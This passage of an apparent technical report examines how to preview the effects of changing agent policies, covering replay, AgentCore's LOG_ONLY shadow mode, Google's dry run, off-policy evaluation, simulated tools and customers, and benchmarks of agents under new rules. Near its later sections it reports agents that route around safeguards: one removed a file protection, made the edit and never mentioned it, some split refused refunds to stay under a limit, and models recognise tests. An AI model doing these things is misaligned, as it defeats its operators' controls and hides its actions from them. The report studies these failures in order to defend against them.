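| Whether the call went out, whether it took effect, and what came back | Two logged requests may be two refunds, or one refund and a retry |
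| For a model acting as judge, everything it read and the model's version | A different context or model may change the verdict |

The row on outcomes draws on *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). If an agent appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice, a reader usually can't tell from a plain transcript whether the payment service acted on both. Jarmak recommends recording separately that a call was sent, that it took effect in the outside system, and that its result was saved, so that a crash between two of these steps shows up as a missing record.

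An organisation can check its log before relying on it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) presents a tool that scores whether the record of an agent's decision meets six preconditions for replay under altered conditions, including one on the permission and policy state. The tool does not run replays, but it reports when a record lacks the information needed for one.

Fuller logs create privacy risks. Jarmak points out that stable identifiers can expose sensitive relationships between users, agents and actions, and that a central store of them needs access controls, redaction and a limit on how long the data is kept. The refund company's log would contain details from passports. Redacting those details protects customers but may delete the values a future rule would test.

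### Shadow mode in AgentCore

In shadow mode, the engine evaluates the new rule when the request is made, while the account type, the path and the shared state are available, so the company doesn't need to reconstruct them later. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* documents this for AgentCore, the service that hosts the refund tool in the AWS tutorial.

Each policy in AgentCore is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. Only the active policies determine whether a call goes through. The engine also evaluates every LOG_ONLY policy on the same call and records whether it matched and whether it would have changed the decision had it been active. The decision-flip metric counts the calls whose decision would have changed. If the refund company tests a LOG_ONLY rule that forbids refunds above $200, the rule will match 100 requests a week. The active policy already denies the 20 that exceed $500, so the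 metric will show 80 flips.

AWS calls this metric the key signal for promoting a policy to active, and says a sustained zero means that promotion won't block current traffic. How long the metric should stay at zero depends on the volume of requests. If a trial policy would change none of the decisions on 1,000 requests in a week, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three requests a week, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that later weeks resemble the first, which isn't true of work that agents do only at the end of a quarter.

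LOG_ONLY mode also helps in choosing a threshold. Some AgentCore policies use a classifier that scores a text, for example for violent content, and forbid the call if the score is above a set value. AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY with a plausible value such as 0.7 and collecting scores for days or weeks. A company with labelled examples can then calculate, for each possible threshold, what share of the blocked texts would be harmful and what share of the harmful texts would be blocked. If there are no labels, people read and classify samples of texts with high, middle and low scores.

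AWS's example ends by lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and making the policy active in a single command, so the enforced version has never run in shadow mode. The collected scores can replace that trial only if they include texts that scored between 0.65 and 0.7, and AWS doesn't make clear whether they do. According to its instructions, every request produces a score, but its list of metrics describes the score as belonging to a policy that matched, and a text scoring 0.68 doesn't match a policy set at 0.7. A team should check that its own data includes these scores before lowering a threshold this way.

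Other documented limits are smaller. A change takes a few seconds to reach the engine. The lists of matching and flipping policies stop at 1,000 entries per request. The evaluation of trial policies can be incomplete, and a separate metric counts how often that happens. If that count is high, a zero in the flip metric is weak evidence that no decisions would flip.

### Two blind spots

AgentCore evaluates each trial policy alongside all the active policies but independently of the other trial policies. Suppose the refund company plans two changes together. One permits refunds up to $2,000, and the other forbids refunds above $500 to any customer whose bank details changed in the past week, a common sign of fraud. The higher limit shows 15 flips a week. The fraud rule shows none, because the active policy already denies everything above $500. The fraud rule will matter as soon as the higher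 limit takes effect, but someone reading the metrics could conclude that it does nothing and drop it. The 15 flips also overstate the combined effect of the two changes, since the fraud rule would have stopped some of those refunds.

A second limitation is that the metric measures what would happen if the trial policy were added to the active ones. Many changes replace an old rule instead, and for those the metric can be badly wrong. Cedar allows a call if at least one permission matches and no rule forbids it, so a stricter permission has no effect while the looser one is still active.

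| Trial policy | Planned release | Weekly flips in the trial | Weekly flips after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit up to $200 | Replaces the $500 rule | 0 | 80 to deny |
| Forbid above $200 | Joins the $500 rule | 80 to deny | 80 to deny |
| Permit up to $2,000 | Replaces the $500 rule | 15 to permit | 15 to permit |

The first and second rows describe the same change to the refund limit. A company that writes the change as a new permission sees a reassuring count of zero denials, but denials begin when it deletes the old rule.

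Removing a prohibition is also difficult to preview. Suppose the company has been enforcing its rule against outside e-mail after opening identity documents, finds that the rule blocks messages to customers, and wants a narrower rule that exempts them. A trial of the narrower rule shows no flips, because the broad rule already blocks everything the narrower one would. The metrics don't show which e-mails would go out if the broad rule were removed. AgentCore can move an active policy back to LOG_ONLY and keep counting what it would have blocked, but the policy is then no longer enforced, so those e-mails are sent. If the company does this, it should activate the narrower rule first.

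Comparing the decisions of the complete proposed policy set with those of the complete current set avoids both problems. Uber does this for past accesses with two engines. An organisation could do the same for live requests by sending a copy of each one to a second engine whose decisions it doesn't enforce.

### Google's dry run, and the harm that continues during a trial

Google's Agent Gateway sits between agents and the tools or services they call. Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* describes a dry-run mode for the whole gateway, which lets all traffic through and only writes audit logs, without enforcing any access policies. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes the same mode for rules written in plain English and applied by a model. Every tool call proceeds whatever the verdict, and the log records the verdict and the model's reason. These reasons are useful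 when a rule is too strict because they show how the model interpreted it.

In both cases the setting belongs to the extension that connects the gateway to a policy service, so it covers all the policies behind that extension. AgentCore has an equivalent setting for a whole engine as well as one for single policies. Testing one new rule with an extension-wide dry run suspends any rules the extension already enforces, which matters for a gateway in use but not for a new one with no rules in force. If the refund company enforced its $500 limit through such an extension, a week's dry run would let through the 20 requests above $500 that the limit normally stops, worth more than $17,500 in total.

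Google's tutorial *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to Google MCP* covers the move from dry run to enforcement. The reader gives every agent in the project access to every registered destination, asks the agent two questions about a small database of DJs, and checks the log, where all the sample entries read "ALLOWED". This confirms that the policy will allow legitimate traffic once it is enforced. It doesn't test whether the policy blocks anything, which would require sending a request that ought to fail. The gateway is also configured to let traffic through during the dry run if the policy service doesn't answer within a second, but to block it under enforcement. A slow service could therefore stop the agents after the switch even if the dry run showed no problems.

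Unlike replay, shadow mode lets whatever the new rule is meant to prevent continue during the trial, even when the old policies stay in force. Testing the intended $200 limit this way for two weeks means paying 160 refunds that the limit would have held back. If the company wants the lower limit because it suspects fraud in that range, some of those payments are the losses it is trying to stop, so it would do better to replay last month's log, which takes minutes, and then enforce the rule. A trial of a looser rule doesn't have this problem, because the old rule still denies the calls in question and customers only wait longer for the improvement.

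### After the first flip

Replay and shadow mode both hold the agent's behaviour fixed, which is an advantage when comparing rules. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) deliberately applies four enforcement conditions to the same model-produced request, so that any difference comes from the enforcement rather than from a change in the request. But a real agent responds to a refusal, so once the new policy would have refused an action, the rest of the record describes a run that wouldn't have happened.

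If the refund agent asked for $1,200 in a recorded run, was refused, and then received $500, a replay under the $2,000 limit would approve both requests and report $1,700 in refunds. Had that limit been in force, the agent would have received the $1,200 and had no reason to make the second request. Replay can also understate refunds. Under the $200 limit, it counts a $350 request as denied, but the agent might then ask for $175 twice, and the company would pay the same amount as before.

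Experiments suggest that an agent's path changes quickly when its chosen action is unavailable. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases, and the words on the pages they had reached overlapped by about half. Removing the option resembles a policy denial, but a denied agent usually gets an error message, whereas here the option was missing from the list.

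*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured a different intervention more carefully. It interrupted coding agents partway through a task and let another model take over. It also restarted runs from the same point with the original model to measure how much runs differ by chance. Switching models changed 61–94% of the later actions, clearly more than in these comparison runs. When the switch came early, about three-quarters of the runs diverged at the very next action, and only 3–8% of the recorded states were still valid. Predictions stitched together from the logs were wrong on every outcome related to success. Replacing the model disturbs a run far more than changing one rule, so these figures don't apply to policy edits. However, one small model diverged from itself in 90–96% of restarts, so some of the separation after a removed action in the web-browsing result may be due to chance.

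If a new rule flips no decisions in a recorded run, the record still shows what would happen under that rule, provided the agent hasn't been told about it. If the rule does flip a decision, the record is reliable only up to and including the first flip. A replay report should therefore count the tasks with at least one flip and mark every decision after the first flip as unknown, because a plain total of flips would mix reliable results with unknown ones.

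The old policy has also shaped which requests and outcomes are in the log. Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means the whole system's way of choosing actions, here the agent together with its rules. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states the aim as estimating

J(new) = E[R(τ)], with paths τ drawn from the new system,

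where R(τ) is how well a path turns out. The log contains paths drawn from the old system, so their plain average is biased. Giving more weight to the paths that the new system would take more often can correct this, but only for actions that the old system sometimes took. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) explains this requirement, known as support: an outcome predicted well for logged actions isn't thereby known for an action the log never contains.

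A hard limit removes support completely. Under the $500 rule, the probability of a completed $1,200 refund is zero, so reweighting the log cannot show how such refunds turn out. The company knows what followed the 15 refusals each week, but not what would have happened if it had paid. For the 80 requests between $200 and $500, the log shows only what happened after payment, so the effect of refusing them is unknown. The count of 15 may also be too low. If the agent's instructions mention the $500 limit, or if customers have learned of it, many larger requests never reached the engine, and they may begin to arrive once the limit rises.

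*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* makes forecasts by training a model of the environment on the logs and simulating the new system inside it. These forecasts are only as good as the simulation, which is weakest for actions the logs don't contain. To find out what agents do after a new refusal or permission, an organisation has to run them under the new rule, either in a test environment or on a small part of the fleet.

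## How agents behave when the rules change

Experiments that run agents under a new rule differ in how the agent learns of the rule and whether anything stops it from breaking it. The refund company has the same options. If it lowers the limit only in the policy engine, the agent has to discover the change. If it edits only the agent's instructions, the agent knows the new limit but can still exceed it. Most companies would want to do both, but that case has the least direct evidence.

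The effect also depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the rule. The engine enforces a stricter limit immediately, so an agent still working from the old limit wastes calls on requests that are refused and may promise customers money it can't send. A looser limit has no effect until the agent requests something the old limit prohibited, which the engine can't make it do.

### Rules the agent has to discover

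*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice an unannounced rule change. In each of 256 episodes, an agent handles a series of cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, and picks one of four responses, ordered from weakest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the best response from some of the data in the case. The agent can test invented cases to work out the rule, and receives a score for its choices. Partway through, the researchers replace one of the factors in the rule and reverse the effect of another.

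On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, two of the eight models stayed near 0 throughout. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own earlier levels.

The researchers also asked each agent to describe the rule just before it changed and again at the end, then compared the two descriptions with the actual change.

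| Model | Score over the whole episode | Real changes the model identified | Reported changes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 58.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 45.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 39.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 23.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 9.2% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 14.9% | 19.2% |
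| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The agent gave the same description both times in 36.3% of the eligible episodes. Agents noticed more easily when a different factor mattered than when a familiar factor's effect was reversed. Requiring them to try more cases raised the average number tried from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. The task is harder than necessary because the agent normally can't see earlier cases or its own past choices. Keeping them visible raised the average score by 9.4 points.

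The size of the drop can't be used to predict the effect of a stricter limit in a policy engine, because an agent whose request for $350 is refused has an explicit sign that something has changed, while these agents had to infer it from lower scores. Loosening a limit without telling the agent is a closer match, and in one way it is worse, because the agent gets no signal at all. If the company raised the limit to $1,000 but changed it only in the engine, an agent that had learned to turn down claims above $500 could keep doing so indefinitely.

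### Rules the agent is told

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much an explanation helps. It extends τ-bench with tasks in which the written policy differs from what the company wants. For example, the airline's written policy offers a certificate for a delayed flight to customers who complain and want to change or cancel, but the company means to compensate those who complain whether or not they change anything. The written policy is never corrected, but the agent gets feedback after each task and then faces new versions of the same problem. A second model turns the feedback into notes on what each tool may do, and the agent can look these up.

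The results below are for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline versions of these problems.

| What the agent learns from | Success in a single run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed text only | 1% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail plus an explanation of the right action | 74% | 48% |
| The exact clarification, written by a person | 90% | 87% |

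With explanations, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same problems rose from 30% to 72%. The agent sometimes applied a lesson too broadly. After feedback that flight insurance covers more than health and weather, it also allowed a voluntary cancellation that the insurance doesn't cover, and needed another correction. The experiment included only 21 of these airline problems, and each came right after the task that taught the lesson, so it doesn't show how well the lessons last.

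In the paper's main examples, an agent that follows the text refuses something the company wants to allow. A policy engine can't fix this, because it only checks the calls an agent makes. The results therefore apply directly when a company loosens a rule, even one that an engine enforces. The company should state the new permission exactly rather than leave agents to work it out from corrections.

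Rule changes often reach an agent through many documents. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulates an airline with more than 10,000 internal documents and chats. One model, the builder, reads them and writes a customer-support agent. The airline's rules then change in five rounds as documents are added, edited or archived, and the builder has to update the agent without a list of the changes. Six builders each tried six designs, and all the support agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of customer tickets that the agents resolved correctly.

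| How the support agent stores and finds the rules | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, read with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rewritten prompts, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, read with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, searched through an index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
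| Original documents, searched through an index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Both designs that kept the original documents did 7 points worse on changed rules than on unchanged ones. The other four ranged from 2 points better to 5 points worse. Devanathan and colleagues instead compare changed rules with new ones, which gives the two original-document designs larger gaps of 11 and 13 points. But the unchanged, changed and new groups contain different tickets, and each combination of builder and design ran only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

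A likely reason for the pattern is that original documents keep the old rule next to the new one, while a builder that rewrites its notes replaces the old rule. When the agent had every rule it needed, it succeeded on about seven in ten tickets, but on only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had piled up. So when the refund company announces a $200 limit, it should also remove the old $500 limit from every text the agent can read.

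Even an agent that has the right rule may not follow it. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten of the simulated airline's agents paid them money they weren't owed, including agents whose files contained the rule against it. If the engine enforced a correct rule, the same agents would keep attempting these payments, but the engine would refuse them.

### Rules that get lost on the way to the model

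An agent can also lose a rule it has been given. Before each action, the surrounding software assembles the text the model will read, and when a task grows long, it cuts or summarises older material. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured whether a rule survives this. The study took 1,996 points in recorded customer-service and coding runs where the agent was about to act, added a rule, and simulated having less and less room for the text.

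A rule placed in the protected part of the context, which holds the system's standing instructions, survived however much other material was added, but the same rule often disappeared or weakened when it was placed in an early message of the task. With software that keeps only a fixed amount of recent text, the rule in the early message survived in 15% of cases when other material filled half the available space, and in none when it filled three-quarters or more. Software that summarises older text kept the rule intact until other material filled the space, and then weakened it every time. A summary might turn "delete only if verification succeeds" into "clean up when appropriate".

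The study doesn't show how often this happens, because the material in the original recordings never took up more than about 11% of the space. It also measured whether the rule was present, not whether the agent obeyed it. In 90 further trials with five models, no model proposed an unsafe action, although the rule was missing or altered in 20 of them. The tool descriptions still contained hints about what was allowed, which may have helped.

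The software may cut a message inserted into a running task ("the limit is now $200"), so a company should put the new limit in the protected instructions. If the rule is enforced, losing the message causes extra refusals but doesn't let forbidden refunds through.

### Old rules and newer models

Rules can also become unnecessary when the model changes. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) reran five tasks from a personal repository where coding agents had made mistakes, with and without the fix that had followed each mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those it didn't make the mistake even without the fix.

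The exception involved an automated check that rejected the agent's change and listed the lines that were wrong. After adding a new file of instructions, the agent left outdated counts elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs without the check. With the check, it corrected every count in both of the runs it finished. A written rule about estimates made no apparent difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which greatly overestimated how long tasks would take in two of three runs whether or not its instructions contained the rule.

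The study used one repository and three runs per condition, so it is weak evidence that any particular rule has become unnecessary. Three mistakes didn't recur, but only one of those cases involved removing a written rule. Still, the study is a reason to record which model a rule was tested on and to repeat the test after a model upgrade.

Sonnet 5.5 declined the fifth task in all six runs because of another rule in the repository, which nobody had changed. That rule told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. The replay used old files but the computer's real clock, so the deadlines looked imminent. A company that tests a policy on old tasks should set the clock to match, or it may blame the new policy for refusals caused by the date.

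### Rules enforced outside the agent

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how enforcing restrictions affects agents that haven't been told about them. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, once without restrictions and once with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. The operating system applied the limits, so an agent learned of them only when a command failed.

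All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the restrictions, but the sizes of the two changes varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost per task rose by 21.4%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible, which can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's drop. Most of the rest of Sonnet 5's drop must have come from tasks that still had a permitted solution.

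Announcing the limits might have prevented some of this loss, because agents could have planned around them from the start. The experiment didn't test this, and the agents had nobody to ask for help.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a rule that is both announced and enforced. The agents' instructions include a customer-service policy, and a policy engine enforces a coded version of it. The paper compares agents without the engine, agents that learn only that a call didn't go through, and agents that also learn which rule they broke and get a hint about what to do.

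| Qwen model | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When refusals came with reasons, enforcement had no statistically significant effect on task success. Four of the five models did better with reasons than with bare refusals, but the largest model did worse. Each task ran only once per condition, so that could be chance. The models were also small, and stronger ones may react differently.

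Two of the coded rules were stricter than the policy in the agents' instructions, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the engine stopped. A company that tightens its engine's rules without updating the instructions creates the same mismatch, and can expect the engine to stop calls that the instructions allow.

The loss was much larger on another benchmark, where the researchers let the agents read records but not change them. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it stayed the same on the telecoms tasks, which didn't require changing records. A better error message can't help an agent complete a task when the policy leaves no permitted way to do it.

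Davidovich et al. and Sankar et al. both compared separate runs, each with its rules fixed from the start. Their results suggest how agents will work once a new limit has been in place for a while, but provide little evidence about the hours after the switch, when some agents are halfway through tasks they planned under the old limit.

### What agents do after a refusal

Many agents retry a call after it is blocked. In experiments by Sankar and colleagues, giving agents reasons for the block reduced these repeated attempts and increased the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. That is still a small share of the calls blocked, but many of those calls had no acceptable version. For example, an agent trying to cancel a non-refundable ticket should not succeed on the second attempt.

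Agents sometimes benefit more from being interrupted than from being told why. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker that sends a doubtful call back to the agent with an explanation. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on airline tasks rose from 50% to 72% in a single trial. Sending back every call that would change a record, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left success at 50%. But with gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back at random helped as much as the real checks. These results don't transfer fully to a hard limit, because the checker lets the agent revise a call at most twice and then allows the next attempt through unchecked.

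An agent can also hand a blocked case to a person. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The engine blocked the second attempt because the customer had confirmed only the first. The agent then told the customer about the block and passed the case to a human colleague, naming the rule. The company probably wants this for a refund above $200, if it has staff to take the cases.

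Agents may give up too early or too late. In the telecoms tasks of *Think Before You Act*, agents usually failed by handing the customer over before trying every step. When the checker also returned a list of untried steps, all eight models improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 39.5% of tasks in all three runs to 80.7%. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend on how customers respond. By contrast, when Davidovich and colleagues restricted coding agents, the additional failed runs mostly ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution, and few stopped early.

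A bare refusal also leaves people stuck. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines public reports of incidents with coding agents, including three in which an action the user had clearly authorised was blocked with no way forward. In one product the only explanation was "blocked by policy". One user took the application apart to find out why and discovered that a saved setting was overriding the visible one.

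Trying another route is harder to judge. Of the 82 coding tasks that remained possible under restrictions, 32 needed a different solution from the benchmark's own, and an agent that found one was doing its job. But some agents defeat the purpose of the rule. In one example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent that was blocked from editing a protected file removed the protection, made the edit and never mentioned it. By the paper's standard, it should have reported the block and waited. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A log of permitted and denied calls doesn't show this either, so a reviewer should read the tasks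 in which an agent succeeded after a denial.

For the refund limit, the company should watch for agents splitting a refused $350 refund into two of $175. These experiments give no estimate of how often agents do this, so the company would have to count it in its own tests. Helpful error messages could make it more common. Sankar and colleagues also built a search for the nearest permitted version of a refused call, which succeeded for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by the values in the call. The nearest permitted version of a $350 refund is $200, which leaves the customer $150 short and gives the agent a reason to send a second payment. A limit on the total refunded per order would stop that. The refusal message should also include an instruction to pass the case to a person, since an agent given only the limit may keep each payment under it.

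## What a full policy-impact preview requires

The refund company has to run its own agents under the new limit, before any customer is affected, to learn how often they would split a refused refund. Such runs are the core of a full policy-impact preview, which has to answer seven questions.

| Question | Data and method needed | Best available today |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions flip? | A full log of requests, replayed under the complete old and new policies, plus a solver for requests the log lacks | Reliable for coded rules; a model acting as judge needs repeated runs |
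| How do agents then act? | Saved tasks, restarted under both policies in a copy of the environment | Simulated conversations, which can reveal large differences but not small ones |
| Which tasks fail? | The same runs, with a check of the final records and of what each customer was owed | Automatic checks of the records, which often disagree with customers |
| How many approvals reach people? | Hand-overs in the same runs, multiplied by the time each case takes | An estimate from simulation, corrected by a small live trial |
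| How do policies and agents that share state interact? | All pending changes tested together, with several agents using one copy of the records | Controlled tests on a single database |
| Which outside systems do agents touch? | A sealed copy that logs every attempted connection | Works well for commands that run inside a container |
| Which effects could nobody reverse? | A label on each tool for the kind of effect it has | Labels that people write by hand |

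Most of the questions after the first depend on what agents do once a decision has changed.

### Running both policies from the same point

The method that fixed-behaviour tests lack is paired re-execution:

1. Take tasks from the recent log and restore each one to the moment before the old and new policies first disagree.
2. In a sealed copy of the environment, let the agent continue several times under the old policy and several times under the new one.
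3. Score each run, for example by whether the customer got the money and whether a person had to step in.
4. Average the differences over all *n* tasks:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [mean outcome of task i under the new policy − mean outcome of task i under the old policy].

Because both sets of runs start from the same point, differences in task difficulty cancel out. If the agent's instructions change along with the rule, the company has to run the tasks from the beginning, since the agent may behave differently long before it reaches the limit.

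The runs under the old policy also test the copy itself. The company already knows what its agents did under that policy, so if the copied agents behave differently, something in the copy is wrong.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a similar method at OpenAI to test new models instead of new rules. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how common each would be after release. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the forecast had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

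The researchers looked for the cause of the forecast errors by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the test environment and comparing the results with its live behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. The worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if that environment had been a perfect copy of the live one.

Real starting points also help because models often recognise a test and may behave better in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of benchmark runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled restarted conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Their method generates only one reply, but a policy preview has to follow the agent for many steps after a refusal.

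### The refund limit and the e-mail rule, run forward

The $200 limit newly denies 80 requests a week. Suppose paired runs show that agents pass 50 of them to a person, split 20 into smaller refunds and drop 10.

| What the agent does | Requests a week | Paid without review | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the case to a person | 50 | $0 | 50 |
| Splits the refund | 20 | $4,020 to $10,000 | 0 |
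| Drops the request | 10 | $0 | 0 |

If each case takes ten minutes, the 50 hand-overs add 8 hours and 20 minutes of work a week. A quarter of the refunds above $200 would go out in full without review, and the log would show them as at least 40 ordinary small payments. A company that planned from the 80 flips would have set aside 13 hours and 20 minutes a week and wrongly believed that a person was looking at every refund above $200.

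If reviewers then approved 40 of their 50 cases, customers would still receive 60 of the 80 refunds. The limit would stop only 20, including the 10 that agents dropped, and customers may have been owed some of those refunds.

The company can also use the runs to test a fix, such as a limit on the total refunded per order. If agents then passed the 20 split cases to a person too, reviewers would have 70 cases to review, which would take 11 hours and 40 minutes.

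The planned rule against outside e-mail after an identity check causes a different problem. Suppose a customer asks for a $150 refund to a new bank account, and the agent opens the customer's passport to verify their identity. The engine permits the refund, which is below the limit, but blocks the confirmation e-mail. A replay would list the blocked e-mail but not what happens next. The customer might write again, and a second agent that finds no confirmation in the correspondence might pay the refund again. To detect this, the preview has to include both agents and the records they share.

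The two new rules also affect each other. Suppose the agent had checked identity documents in 30 of the 50 cases it passes to a person. A preview of the limit alone would show 50 orderly hand-overs, but with both rules in force, the agent couldn't e-mail those 30 customers to say that a person was looking at their case.

### Restoring the model and the environment

The preview should use the model version, instructions and tool definitions that will be in force at release. To check the copy against the log, the company also needs the model that produced the log, which may no longer be available. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for an experiment but couldn't use it because the provider had retired it.

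In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a restorable environment exactly. Let σ save a state *s* and let ρ restore it. The environment is "forkable" for *h* steps if any fixed sequence of *h* actions leads to the same distribution of results from ρ(σ(s)) as from *s*. They use this property to train coding agents by returning to an earlier step, trying a different action, and comparing the final results. They train only on tasks that behaved consistently when rerun.

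Even a single machine's state is hard to save completely. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that files and the memory of running programs must be restored together, because a restored program may otherwise run with files that have changed. Common methods save only one of the two. A file-system snapshot saves the files in 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a snapshot of a virtual machine's memory saves the running programs in 0.2 to 2 seconds.

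*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves both, including the memory of an open web browser. The system has to close network connections when it restores a state, and its checks can't prove that the copy is identical, especially if outside services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) extends saving and copying to remote services, including those with no save or copy function of their own. But the refund company can't copy its customers or their banks, so it needs substitutes for them.

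### How accurate are simulated tools?

A language model can simulate a tool by writing a plausible reply to each call. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, do this. Each model received the current records, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and the updated records.

The models got the records right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something, or 19–25% with reasoning switched on. In a larger set of tests, accuracy fell from 53–81% for one change to 1–6% for five.

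These figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem, because a prediction counted as wrong if any value differed, including timestamps that nobody could know without running the tool. But many of the errors would be hard to notice. On calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave a perfectly correct reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the records wrong. In a preview, the agent would read, for example, that a refund had succeeded, even though the customer's balance was wrong.

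The simulated tools also applied rules that don't exist. When asked to store three valid wildlife sightings, four models refused, three of them wrongly reporting that the latitudes were invalid. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found the same weakness when it compared simulated tools with 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app. Tools simulated from the documentation alone scored only 53.3% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, largely because they rejected valid calls. In a preview, someone could mistake such a rejection for an effect of the new policy.

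An error that affects both policies equally cancels out in a paired comparison. But models simulate tools least accurately when a call changes records, and most policies restrict those calls.

*SynthTools* (2025) reports a much better figure, with 86% of simulated responses correct. A second model judged whether each response was valid, and it was right in 680 of 698 test cases. A response can pass this check without matching what a real service would have done, which may explain much of the gap.

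Writing the important tools as ordinary code with a small database behind them is safer. *MultiVerse* (2026) does this for whole services, but one of the main functions in its version of Google Docs supports only 5 of the 40 request types that the real one accepts. The refund company needs only a few tools, so it could cover them more fully.

Data from past runs helps simulate tools that are too varied to code by hand. Williams and colleagues simulated the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, then showed a model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. With a plain simulator, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access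 to network services. However, a simulated ending can look real and still leave the records wrong. The original conversation also becomes less useful as the new run moves away from it, as it will after a refusal.

### How accurate are simulated customers?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They then repeated the tasks with the same agent, using 31 models as the customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier, with the agent's success rate as high as 77.8%.

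The simulated customers were more polite than people, gave more information at once and complained less. With GPT-4o as the customer, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. A real customer who is refused under a stricter policy may argue, threaten to leave or ask for a manager, so a preview with patient simulated customers will probably underestimate how many cases reach a person. Changing one model's instructions to make it more realistic brought some of its habits closer to people's but made the overall match worse.

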